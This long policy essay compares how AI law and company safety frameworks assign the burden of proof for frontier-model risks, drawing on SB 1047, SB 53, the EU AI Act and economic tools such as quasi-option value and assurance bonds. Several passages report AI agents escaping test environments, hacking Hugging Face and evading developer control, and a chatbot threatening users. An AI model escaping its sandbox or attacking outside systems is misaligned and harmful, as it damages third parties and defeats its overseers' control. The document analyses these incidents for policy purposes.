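Some fears about AI have been stronger than the evidence for them. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because people might use it for fake news or spam. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI and the many elections due. Kapoor and Narayanan later examined 78 election deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive, and that the makers of the other half could have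 produced something similar cheaply without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan are not neutral judges, but their count is more informative than the predictions.

However, a risk judged to be a false alarm can later become credible. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, in which teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

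People can also overlook benefits that have good evidence behind them. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned 80,000 women to have their scans read with or without AI. They reported in 2023 that radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the other, and had 44 per cent fewer readings to do when using AI. An official who delayed this software out of a general fear of AI could do real harm. But the trial tested a narrow program for reading scans, so a company cannot use it to show that a frontier model will cure cancer. Critics likewise cannot use the Hugging Face break-in as evidence against the scan-reading program.

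The grander promises are as speculative as the fears. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei suggested that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He thought most people underestimate both the benefits and the risks. Andreessen was less balanced in his 2023 manifesto, where he called deaths "a form of murder" if they could have been prevented by an AI that someone stopped from existing. Nordmann had criticised almost exactly the same argument about ageing in 2007.

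It would still be wrong to ignore the cures. About 60 million people die each year out of a world population of roughly eight billion. Suppose that powerful AI would prevent every one of those deaths, which is wildly optimistic. Delaying it by a year would then cost 60 million lives, so the delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of human extinction by at least

60 million / 8,000 million = 0.0075, or 0.75 percentage points

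If AI would prevent a tenth of the deaths, the figure falls to 0.075 percentage points. The calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for waiting. It also treats all deaths alike, although many people who die each year are old and would lose fewer years of life than the average victim of extinction. In a related analysis, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones concludes that it is rational to accept much more existential risk for longer lives than for higher incomes, because extra money matters less to people the more they already have.

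Nobody knows how much a year's delay would reduce the risk, so the formula cannot settle whether to wait, but it does make it harder to be sceptical of only the benefits or only the harms. The cures Amodei predicts and the extinction MIRI warns of both require AI that is far better than people at science and planning. Someone who expects such a system soon enough to count one of these outcomes cannot then dismiss the other because the system is hypothetical.

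## Who has to prove what under AI law and company rules

In the United States and the European Union, a company needs a licence to sell a new drug but not to release a frontier model. Legislators have instead told AI developers to assess risks, publish documents and report accidents. A party with the burden of proof must supply evidence and loses if the evidence is missing. AI law mostly requires developers to supply evidence without ruling against them if it is missing.

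| Law | What the developer must show | To whom, and when | If a danger remains unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | That it took reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or very large losses | The attorney general, up to 30 days after release | Release could go ahead, but the state could sue |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | How it manages catastrophic risk and what its own assessments found | The public, by the day of release | Release can go ahead if the developer's own published rules allow it |
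| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | That it has assessed and reduced serious risks | The European Commission, mostly on request | Release can go ahead, but the Commission can restrict it later |
| US federal law | Nothing specific to frontier models | Nobody | Release can go ahead |

China comes closer to requiring a licence. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the regulator, although much of the assessment concerns political content.

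### SB 1047 and the charge of hypothetical harm

The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* in August 2024. The bill would have applied to models that took more than $100 million and more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm.

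The law would have required developers to run the tests, but no official would have checked them before release. If the tests were inconclusive, a developer could have gone ahead, and an attorney general who disagreed would have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable or the developer careless. The state would usually have lost if nobody had found evidence of either.

The bill's opponents thought even this went too far. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California complained in an open letter of its "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". A legislative analysis from the bill's own side gave them some support, describing the aim as preventing harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist" (quoted in Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

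The charge that the danger was hypothetical was accurate, since no AI model had caused anything like a critical harm. But this was a poor reason to oppose the bill, which mainly required developers to test whether the danger was real rather than banning models because of it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but objected to the bill's focus on large models. He argued that smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. The bill also ignored, he said, whether a company was using its model for something risky or trivial. He wrote that any Californian rule "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

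Newsom's point about smaller models was itself speculative, and if correct, it was a reason to extend the bill. His point about use makes sense for harms such as unfair hiring, which depend on what an employer does with a model. It is weaker for dangers that come from a model's abilities, as the Hugging Face break-in later showed, because no customer was using the agents involved. Newsom did not say how much evidence would be enough, and he offered none for his claim that the bill might curtail innovation. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied in a California State Senate press release that it was "patently absurd" to imply that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

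Newsom then asked the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts for a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Their June 2025 report counted modelling, simulations and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave as evidence alongside observed harm, and did not tell legislators to wait for such harm.

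### SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect the following January. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the day they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

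The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk is gone, and so are the compulsory audits. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The developer now decides which abilities would be dangerous, how to test for them and what to do if the tests are unclear. If its framework treats an unclear result as a pass, the developer can lawfully release the model. In effect, each company sets its own burden of proof, and the state can punish a company for breaking its own rules but not for choosing lenient ones.

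The penalties are also smaller. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. That is at most 0.2 per cent of the revenue of any company the framework rules cover. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation that damaged property would have been 10 per cent of the computing bill for training the model, which is at least $10 million for a model above the $100 million threshold.

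The law's first serious test came within seven months, with the break-in at Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in, which Wiener calls a mistake. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the definition mostly requires death, injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The definition of a critical safety incident also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

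SB 1047 defined a reportable incident more broadly. Its definition included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in within 72 hours. It is much less clear that the vetoed bill would have prevented the break-in. Its ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk made an exception for training and "reasonable evaluation", and the agents were taking part in an evaluation.

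New York and Illinois have since also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) by AEI, a Washington think tank that generally favours free markets. In California, Newsom went further in September 2026 by ordering state agencies to recommend rules on compulsory independent checks, auditors inside companies and emergency shutdown. On 18 November, the state announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). But no Californian law yet sets a standard that a frontier model must meet before release, as Moses noted that month in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so any such law will depend on the next governor.

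### Federal policy

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That December, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that 50 different sets of rules would hold American companies back. Moses lists California's laws among the task force's targets. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the laws stand unless a court or Congress sets them aside.

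No federal statute requires a developer to prove that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government laboratory, has tested some models before release, but under voluntary agreements. Federal law therefore has the clearest presumption in favour of change among the regimes compared here. General laws against fraud and defective products still apply, usually after someone has been hurt.

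A model is the same product in Texas as in California, so it is reasonable to want a single federal rule instead of 50 sets of state rules. But striking down state laws without replacing them would leave nobody with a duty to produce the evidence that a federal rule would need.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has different rules for different kinds of AI. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, resemble European product law. The provider must complete what Fry calls a "conformity assessment" before putting the system on the market, and for most of these uses the provider does the assessment itself.

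Under separate rules for general-purpose models, all providers must keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission on request. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but if the Commission finds the argument not well enough supported, the presumption stands. Missing evidence therefore counts against the company when officials decide whether the stricter duties apply, but it does not stop the company from releasing the model.

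The voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 goes further. Companies that sign it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and not to proceed if the risk is too high. Doubt should therefore count against release, but each company chooses its own margin, so a confident company can make it small.

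The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to that month's Next Web article *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, it can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

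The first cases may concern events that happened before any release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

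Those lawyers have a serious argument. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. This exemption is meant to let scientists experiment without paperwork, and a model that never leaves the laboratory normally hurts nobody outside it.

But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Act requires providers to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The Commission could argue that a test which attacks another company's servers is no longer confined to the laboratory. OpenAI could answer that "real-world" testing means a trial deliberately run outside the laboratory, and that nobody planned for this test to leave it. The Commission would have a better case if the agents ran on versions of a model already on sale, because its provider would then have continuing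 duties. No court has decided the question.

The laws on both sides of the Atlantic focus on release because that is when a product first reaches customers. This works well enough for the weedkiller, which cannot damage a neighbour's field while it is in a closed bottle in a laboratory. But AI agents with access to computers can do damage before release. The biologists at Asilomar saw a similar danger, and their rules applied to experiments.

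*Social Control of Technological Risks* lists dangers from research among those that governments have managed relatively well. Governments may not manage the dangers of AI as well. The National Institutes of Health could impose the Asilomar rules because it paid for much of the research, whereas the companies that train frontier models mostly use investors' money.

### What companies require of themselves

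SB 53 lets companies set their own standards, so the rules for handling doubt in their frameworks matter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 had the clearest rule. If the company could not show that a model was below a dangerous threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon, but it could no longer rule this out, so it released the model with stronger filters and security.

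OpenAI did much the same two months later with an agent for ChatGPT. The company's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model with "high" capability in a dangerous field. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level in biology, but treated it as if it had. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 uses early-warning tests, which are meant to show that a model is nearing a critical level of capability before it gets there. If a model reaches that level, the company reviews the case for its safety before releasing it.

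So for biological weapons, doubt has counted against these companies' models, but it has only led the companies to add safeguards. They still released the product in both 2025 cases. This can be a good compromise, since most users never notice a filter that blocks questions about pathogens. But someone then has to decide how much evidence is enough to show that the safeguards work. At all three companies, the people who decide work for the company that wants to sell the model.

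Competition can also change the standard. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards, though the company promises to say so publicly and to check that the overall risk does not rise much. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training more powerful models, whether or not rivals also stopped, if it could not make them safe. It explained that its tests often could not show whether a model was dangerous, and that it did not want to stop while less careful companies went ahead.

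Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

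This is a rare case of a developer treating a lack of assurance as enough reason to wait, even before training, when most rules do not yet apply. The delay may have little effect. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and its competitors have made no matching promise. Anthropic can also end the delay at any time, and outsiders cannot check whether the six-week delay achieved its purpose.

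### Should governments wait for evidence?

The phrase "evidence-based AI policy" became popular around the time of the veto. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that "highly committal" policies should require a high standard of evidence for the risks they address. The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to keep existing rules until they understood the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with ordinary computers. On this view, restricting a chatbot that repeats a recipe for poison does little good if a student can find the same recipe in a library.

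This case for waiting is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions the danger of entrenching bad rules. That danger grows once large companies have paid to comply and their smaller competitors cannot afford to. In 2024 nobody knew which precautions would work. If legislators had guessed, they might have required a test that soon became useless, and companies could then have cited a passing result as proof of safety.

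Casper and colleagues, who want early rules that produce evidence, replied that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing an account of what went wrong. Some effects are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily count openly offensive sentences, but subtler prejudices, which are harder to measure, survive in models trained to avoid such sentences. Researchers also pay more attention to performance. Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined 100 influential papers on machine learning and found far more about how well systems worked than about users' rights or ethics.

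A run of successes can mislead too. Casper and colleagues point out that the shuttle Challenger had flown safely nine times before it was destroyed. If the risk was one in 100 per flight, as NASA's engineers estimated, the chance of nine safe flights in a row was

0.99⁹ ≈ 0.91

so the record was almost what one would expect from a dangerous machine. Anyone who demanded evidence of failure before acting would probably have got it only from a disaster.

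Their proposal depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but not process rules. They list 15 possible measures, such as registering models and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025, the European Union had adopted nine in full and five in part. The United States had adopted one, a government institute to study AI safety.

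The two camps are closer on this point than they sound. Bommasani and colleagues reserved their high standard for highly committal policies, and a duty to report incidents hardly counts as one. Bommasani was also a lead writer of the expert report that Newsom commissioned, and SB 53, which drew on that report, consists almost entirely of process rules. The camps mainly disagree about what to do when the process rules have produced some evidence but not enough, and neither gives a figure for how much would be enough.

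Casper and colleagues think these rules impose almost no burden compared with the risks. This is probably true of registration, but not of every item on their list. An independent risk assessment of a frontier model can take skilled people weeks, and if few people are qualified, the assessments will compete with other safety work for their time. Companies also fear that the documents will lead to stricter laws or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that new laws would follow only if the evidence persuaded legislators, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy say they want.

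Druzin and colleagues make the bolder argument that international law already obliges governments to act on the risk of extinction from AI, because states may not wait for certainty under the precautionary principle and the human right to life. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. Even if they are right, a general duty to act would not settle whether California should require audits, a shutdown mechanism or something else.

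### The comparison with tobacco

Casper and colleagues try to make calls for evidence look suspicious by printing three statements without naming the speakers. The statements, which are hard to tell apart, come from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and Lofgren's letter about SB 1047. The paper ends by quoting S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who came to regret his part in the industry's campaign: "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

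The doctor of 1965 and Lofgren both asked for proof in similar words, but their cases differ in how much people knew at the time. A scientist who rightly doubted the swine flu forecast in 1976 could have used the same words. In January 1964 a committee under the US Surgeon General, having reviewed thousands of studies, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The average male smoker's risk was nine to ten times that of a non-smoker. The doctor was therefore asking for more proof of something scientists had already established, while Lofgren was asking for proof of something that had not happened.

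Restricting tobacco too early would also have done less harm than restricting AI too early. If Congress had restricted cigarette advertising in 1955 and the fears had proved false, smokers would have lost very little, but a mistaken restriction on AI could delay a useful medicine. And cigarette companies denied the dangers of their products in public, while several AI companies publicize the dangers of theirs, which sometimes annoys their critics.

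The comparison is stronger for the companies' position, since both industries have had reason to prefer delay and have held much of the evidence. Casper and colleagues found that five of Bommasani's 16 co-authors had ties to AI businesses that the original article did not mention. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it does not make the article's argument wrong.

Chlorofluorocarbons are a closer parallel, because they were useful and scientists predicted the harm before anyone had observed it. In 1975 DuPont, the largest manufacturer, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that the gases were hazardous. In 1988, three years after news of the ozone hole, it announced that it would stop. The doubts were honest at first, unlike those about tobacco, but waiting still did a lot of harm. The parallel therefore supports Casper and colleagues'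 main conclusion even if sceptics about AI regulation are acting in good faith.

California's experience since 2024 is mixed evidence. The state rejected SB 1047, a bill about hypothetical harm. One kind of harm then occurred, and the governor began planning mandatory standards. Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, so the known damage was small compared with the losses the bill was meant to prevent, but the next incident could be worse.

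### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. No AI statute clearly applied, so Bonta relied on the state's general law against unfair business practices and on the much older law of public nuisance. The burden of proof therefore falls where it normally does under a presumption in favour of change. OpenAI could run its test without asking anyone, and the state has to prove after the harm that the company did wrong.

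The central claim of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses and without proper oversight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models during experiments, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI allegedly learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

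Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. None of these allegations has yet been tested at trial. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Associated Press the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. The company says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

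"Foreseeable" can mean that informed people knew the harm was possible, or that OpenAI had specific reasons to expect it from this test. The first is easy to establish, since computer scientists had described the mechanism years earlier. But it proves too little, because almost any accident is foreseeable in that sense once it has happened, and a company that stopped work over every published worry would never test anything. The second would be much more damaging. If agents had already escaped in previous weeks and OpenAI could see this in its own records, the harm was no longer speculative, and OpenAI chose to accept it by continuing the test.

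If every major laboratory has had the same problem, as OpenAI argues in its defence, the company may not have been unusually careless, but it had more reason to expect trouble.

The fines would probably not deter a large company by themselves. As Smalley (2026) explains in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents against both of the defendants named, the total would be

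80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people OpenAI misled, which could make the total far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices and change how it tests its models. An order to change its testing could matter more than the money, because a judge could then set conditions on work that the legislature has left almost entirely to the company.

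The suit could also discourage companies from warning the public. The complaint cites OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, as evidence that it knew the danger. A cautious lawyer might conclude that the company should have said less. Casper and colleagues describe this problem in other industries, where lawyers advise engineers not to put safety concerns in writing because a jury may read them. They would make the documents compulsory, so that a company cannot protect itself by keeping quiet. SB 53 does this for the most serious incidents, but a developer whose agents escape without hurting anyone may have no duty to report the escape.

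## Ways of judging benefits and harms by the same standard

California's suit concerns a harm that has already happened. Other proposals would have people estimate a product's benefits and harms by the same methods before any harm occurs, and consider the uncertainty in both estimates. People could still follow the break-even calculation and act on a small chance of a very large harm.

### Jasanoff's four questions

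Jasanoff calls her technologies of humility "institutionalized habits of thought" and groups them under framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning. She does not apply them to a particular product, but the weedkiller can serve as an example. Suppose an ordinary assessment predicts twenty extra cancers among two million people, and the company forecasts that yields will rise by 8 per cent.

Framing concerns what the product is for. If the purpose is to control weeds, the official has to compare the product with other ways of controlling them. If a different crop rotation would raise yields by 6 per cent, the weedkiller's advantage is only 2 per cent. The comparison can also favour the company. If farmers now spray an older chemical that causes thirty cancers, switching to the new one prevents ten. One of Jasanoff's own examples is the belief that violence is genetic, which may discourage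 people from looking for social causes that a government could address.

To assess vulnerability, the official asks who will be hurt. Assessors already sort people into groups such as children or pregnant women, but Jasanoff objects that they use physical and biological traits and overlook history, place and social ties. Suppose 2,000 seasonal workers mix the chemical by hand, cannot read the label and have no regular doctor. If they suffer five of the twenty cancers, their risk is 1 in 400, while everyone else's is about 1 in 133,000. An assessor who studied exposure thoroughly might also find this difference, but only if somebody had explained how the workers mix the chemical. Jasanoff wants the workers to take part in the analysis for this reason, and because she thinks people should be more than objects of an expert's study.

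Distribution is about who gains and who loses. If the company and the large farms gain 50 units and beekeepers lose 10, a cost-benefit analysis shows a net gain of 40. An official who also considered distribution might approve the product on condition that the winners compensate the beekeepers. Jasanoff complains that governments tend to leave such matters to ethics committees, which they often consult at the end to reassure the public. She also notes that President Clinton told federal agencies in 1994 to develop strategies for environmental justice, but that this had few dramatic results.

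Learning concerns how people will find out what the product did. Jasanoff writes that regulators did not see the need for information on the long-term effects of many chemicals until disasters involving dioxins and methyl isocyanate. For the weedkiller, the official could have some farms leave comparable fields unsprayed and pay someone to count bees on the sprayed and unsprayed fields. If colonies die, the company may blame mites and the beekeepers may blame the spray. Jasanoff expects such disagreements even when the failure itself is obvious, and would have people compare the explanations together instead of searching for a single cause.

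Answering the first three questions could change the official's figures or conditions, and answering the fourth could change what happens after approval. But none of them is directly about how good the evidence for the benefits is. Jasanoff's discussion of learning is about failures, so an official could answer all four questions and still accept the company's 8 per cent figure without checking it.

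### The same evidence for both sides

Stirling (2014) says in *Towards Innovation Democracy* that people rarely examine a product's claimed benefits rigorously, and even more rarely compare them with the benefits of the alternatives. The obvious remedy is to test claims about benefits and harms in the same way. The weedkiller's maker would have to run yield trials on farms it did not choose, including some with poor soil, and publish the results whatever they were.

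American drug law is good evidence that judging benefits and harms by the same standard changes decisions. After Congress required proof in 1962 that new drugs work, the Food and Drug Administration also had scientists review about 3,400 older products that it had cleared only for safety. By 1984 it had found more than a thousand of them ineffective, which meant that patients had been taking the risks of those products without any benefit.

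Trials of benefit take money and time, however, and some products need them less than others. A farmer who buys a bad plough will notice within a day and tell the neighbours, but a patient who recovers after taking a useless pill may recommend it. Regulators should therefore concentrate on benefits that buyers can't easily judge for themselves.

### The value of waiting

Better evidence often takes time, and waiting for it has drawbacks. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out when waiting is worthwhile. They considered a decision about whether to develop land when the development would be irreversible but better information about its consequences would arrive later.

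Suppose the weedkiller has an expected benefit of 90 and a 3 per cent chance of an irreversible harm of 2,000. If waiting a year would reveal whether it is dangerous, the regulator can refuse it in those 3 per cent of cases and still get the benefit in the other 97 per cent.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Sell now | 90 − 0.03 × 2,000 | 30 |
| Wait and learn; the benefit falls to 80 | 0.97 × 80 | 77.6 |
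| Wait and learn; the benefit falls to 30 | 0.97 × 30 | 29.1 |
| Wait and learn nothing, then sell; the benefit falls to 80 | 80 − 0.03 × 2,000 | 20 |

So a product can pass an ordinary cost-benefit test with a score of +30 and still be worth delaying. But if waiting would lose most of the benefit, as it might with a drug for a fast-moving epidemic, going ahead is slightly better. Waiting and going ahead are equally good when the benefit remaining after the delay is 30 / 0.97, or about 31.

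Economists call the gain from being able to use later information the quasi-option value. With a remaining benefit of 80, it is the difference between waiting with and without learning, 77.6 − 20 = 57.6. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) defended the idea against a critic who had confused it with the net advantage of waiting. Unlike the quasi-option value, the net advantage can be negative, as it is in the epidemic. They quote a passage from the 1974 paper in which irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, and people then weigh those benefits "against costs in the usual way". They also warn against adding the quasi-option value to a finished analysis as a separate bonus for caution, because an analyst who has allowed for what people may learn has already counted it.

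They had in mind a common mistake, in which analysts replace an uncertain quantity with its average and then compare the averages. In the example, an analyst who subtracts the same average harm of 60 from the benefit, whether or not the regulator waits, will always find that waiting loses 10.

The argument requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more, according to the account of cost-benefit analysis by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. If there is nothing more to learn, delay only wastes some of the benefit. The OECD also points out that investments can be irreversible. A fishing fleet, for instance, is hard to convert to another use. Similarly, a government that orders expensive precautions may be unable to recover the money if the danger proves imaginary, so the value of waiting can count against the precautions.

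The term "irreversible" is also imprecise. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. It is more useful for regulators to ask how much it would cost to restore what people had before. Restoring a sprayed hedgerow might take ten years, but no amount of money would bring back an extinct bee species.

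### When the harm shows only in use

People can discover some harms only by using a product. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, and they agree with their critic that it strengthens the case for some development. For example, an oil company can't find out whether there is oil off the California coast without drilling a few wells. But they think scientists can usually study environmental harms without development, for example by examining a forest's plants for possible medicines before anyone cuts down the trees. This is too optimistic about new chemicals, since nobody discovered that chlorofluorocarbons were damaging the ozone layer until factories had made a great deal of them.

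Learning by use leads back to the dilemma of control, a problem David Collingridge identified. By the time people know a technology's harms, "control has become costly and slow". In *Responsible research and innovation*, Stilgoe and Guston cite Dutch smart electricity meters. Policymakers recognised the public's worries about privacy too late, and these worries undermined the programme.

In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling complain that many scholars quote the dilemma but ignore Collingridge's remedies. Collingridge wanted governments to keep several options open, to prefer technologies that still work tolerably despite mistakes, and to stop any one technology from becoming too entrenched. Many small power stations, for example, make it easier to change plans than a few huge ones do. He also thought people could avoid big mistakes by learning from similar decisions,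 even when they knew little about the technology itself. Stirling adds that when two options look about equally good, it is reasonable to choose the more reversible one.

Staged release applies these ideas to a single product. A regulator allows limited use, says in advance what to measure, and expands or withdraws the product according to the results. Suppose farmers first spray the weedkiller on 5 per cent of the land for a year, which is enough to reveal any harm. They get 5 per cent of the benefit at once, worth 4.5. If the product is safe, the remaining land brings 95 per cent of 80, or 76, for a total of 80.5. If it is harmful and the damage stays on the treated land, the loss is 100 less the 4.5 gained. The expected result is

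0.97 × 80.5 − 0.03 × 95.5 ≈ 75

This is almost as good as waiting for a perfect warning. But now suppose the product is an engineered plant that can spread from a single district to the whole country. The small trial then risks the full harm of 2,000:

0.97 × 80.5 − 0.03 × 1,995.5 ≈ 18

Staged release works for harms that grow with use. When a single release can start the harm, a trial is worse than selling everywhere at once, because the public still takes the entire risk and gets most of the benefit a year late. Staged release may also miss rare harms, as drug trials do.

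The case of the cancer drug Avastin shows that staged approval can change a decision. In 2008 the Food and Drug Administration approved it for advanced breast cancer on early evidence that it slowed the disease, on condition that the company ran further trials. Those trials found a smaller delay and no sign that patients lived longer, and the drug had serious side effects. The agency withdrew the breast cancer approval in November 2011, over the objections of the company and some patients. By then the drug had been in use for nearly four years, even though the condition had been agreed in advance. Withdrawal would have taken even longer if the agency had needed to work out its grounds after the results came in. AI companies' frameworks also set conditions for release, but the companies themselves judge whether they have met those conditions.

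### Assurance bonds

A regulator could also let a company sell a product if it first deposits money to cover possible damage. Lin (2011), in *Technology Assessment 2.0*, recommends these assurance bonds for technologies whose risks to health and the environment are very uncertain. If harm appears, the deposit pays for it, and if evidence of safety accumulates, the regulator returns some or all of the money. The company therefore has a reason to pay for safety research, which it might otherwise avoid for fear of unfavorable results.

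A bond changes who loses when evidence is missing, and it does so without banning anything. The difficulty is that the company would have to deposit 2,000 to cover the weedkiller's possible harm in full. If the deposit earned one percentage point a year less than the company's other investments, it would cost the company 20 a year, or 100 over five years. That is more than the product's benefit of 90, so the company would abandon a product with a positive expected value. An insurer who believed the 3 per cent figure could cover the risk for less, a little over 60, but regulators use bonds mainly when nobody trusts such a figure.

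If officials set the bond at an affordable level, it may not cover the damage. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2019 that the federal government held bonds worth about $2,100 on average per oil or gas well on public land. Cleaning up an abandoned well cost between $20,000 and $145,000. The damage from an old well is much easier to predict than the damage from a new material.

Bonds are also biased, because they make the company pay for harm to others but do not pay it for benefits to others. A government that wanted to treat harms and benefits alike would have to combine bonds with research grants or prizes.

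### Imagining harms in detail

Insurers can't price a harm that nobody has thought of, so *Dark Speculation* proposes pairing them with scenario writers. Carpenter and colleagues base this plan on a routine that American insurers already follow for terrorism. The federal terrorism insurance programme sends them detailed descriptions of fictional attacks. In one, a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a September day. The insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

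For frontier AI, an agency would write a similar story about a catastrophe, describing the people and machines involved, what each did, and which different action would have prevented the outcome. Underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would separately estimate the risk and revise their estimates as real events occurred. The agency would combine the estimates, publish them with the story, and start on another. Over time, this process would put prices on harms that nobody had previously imagined.

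The calculation is simplest as a yearly average. Suppose the harms already on the list cost an expected 10 units a year. Someone thinks of a new one, and the underwriters give it a 1 in 500 chance each year and a cost of 5,000. It adds

5,000 / 500 = 10

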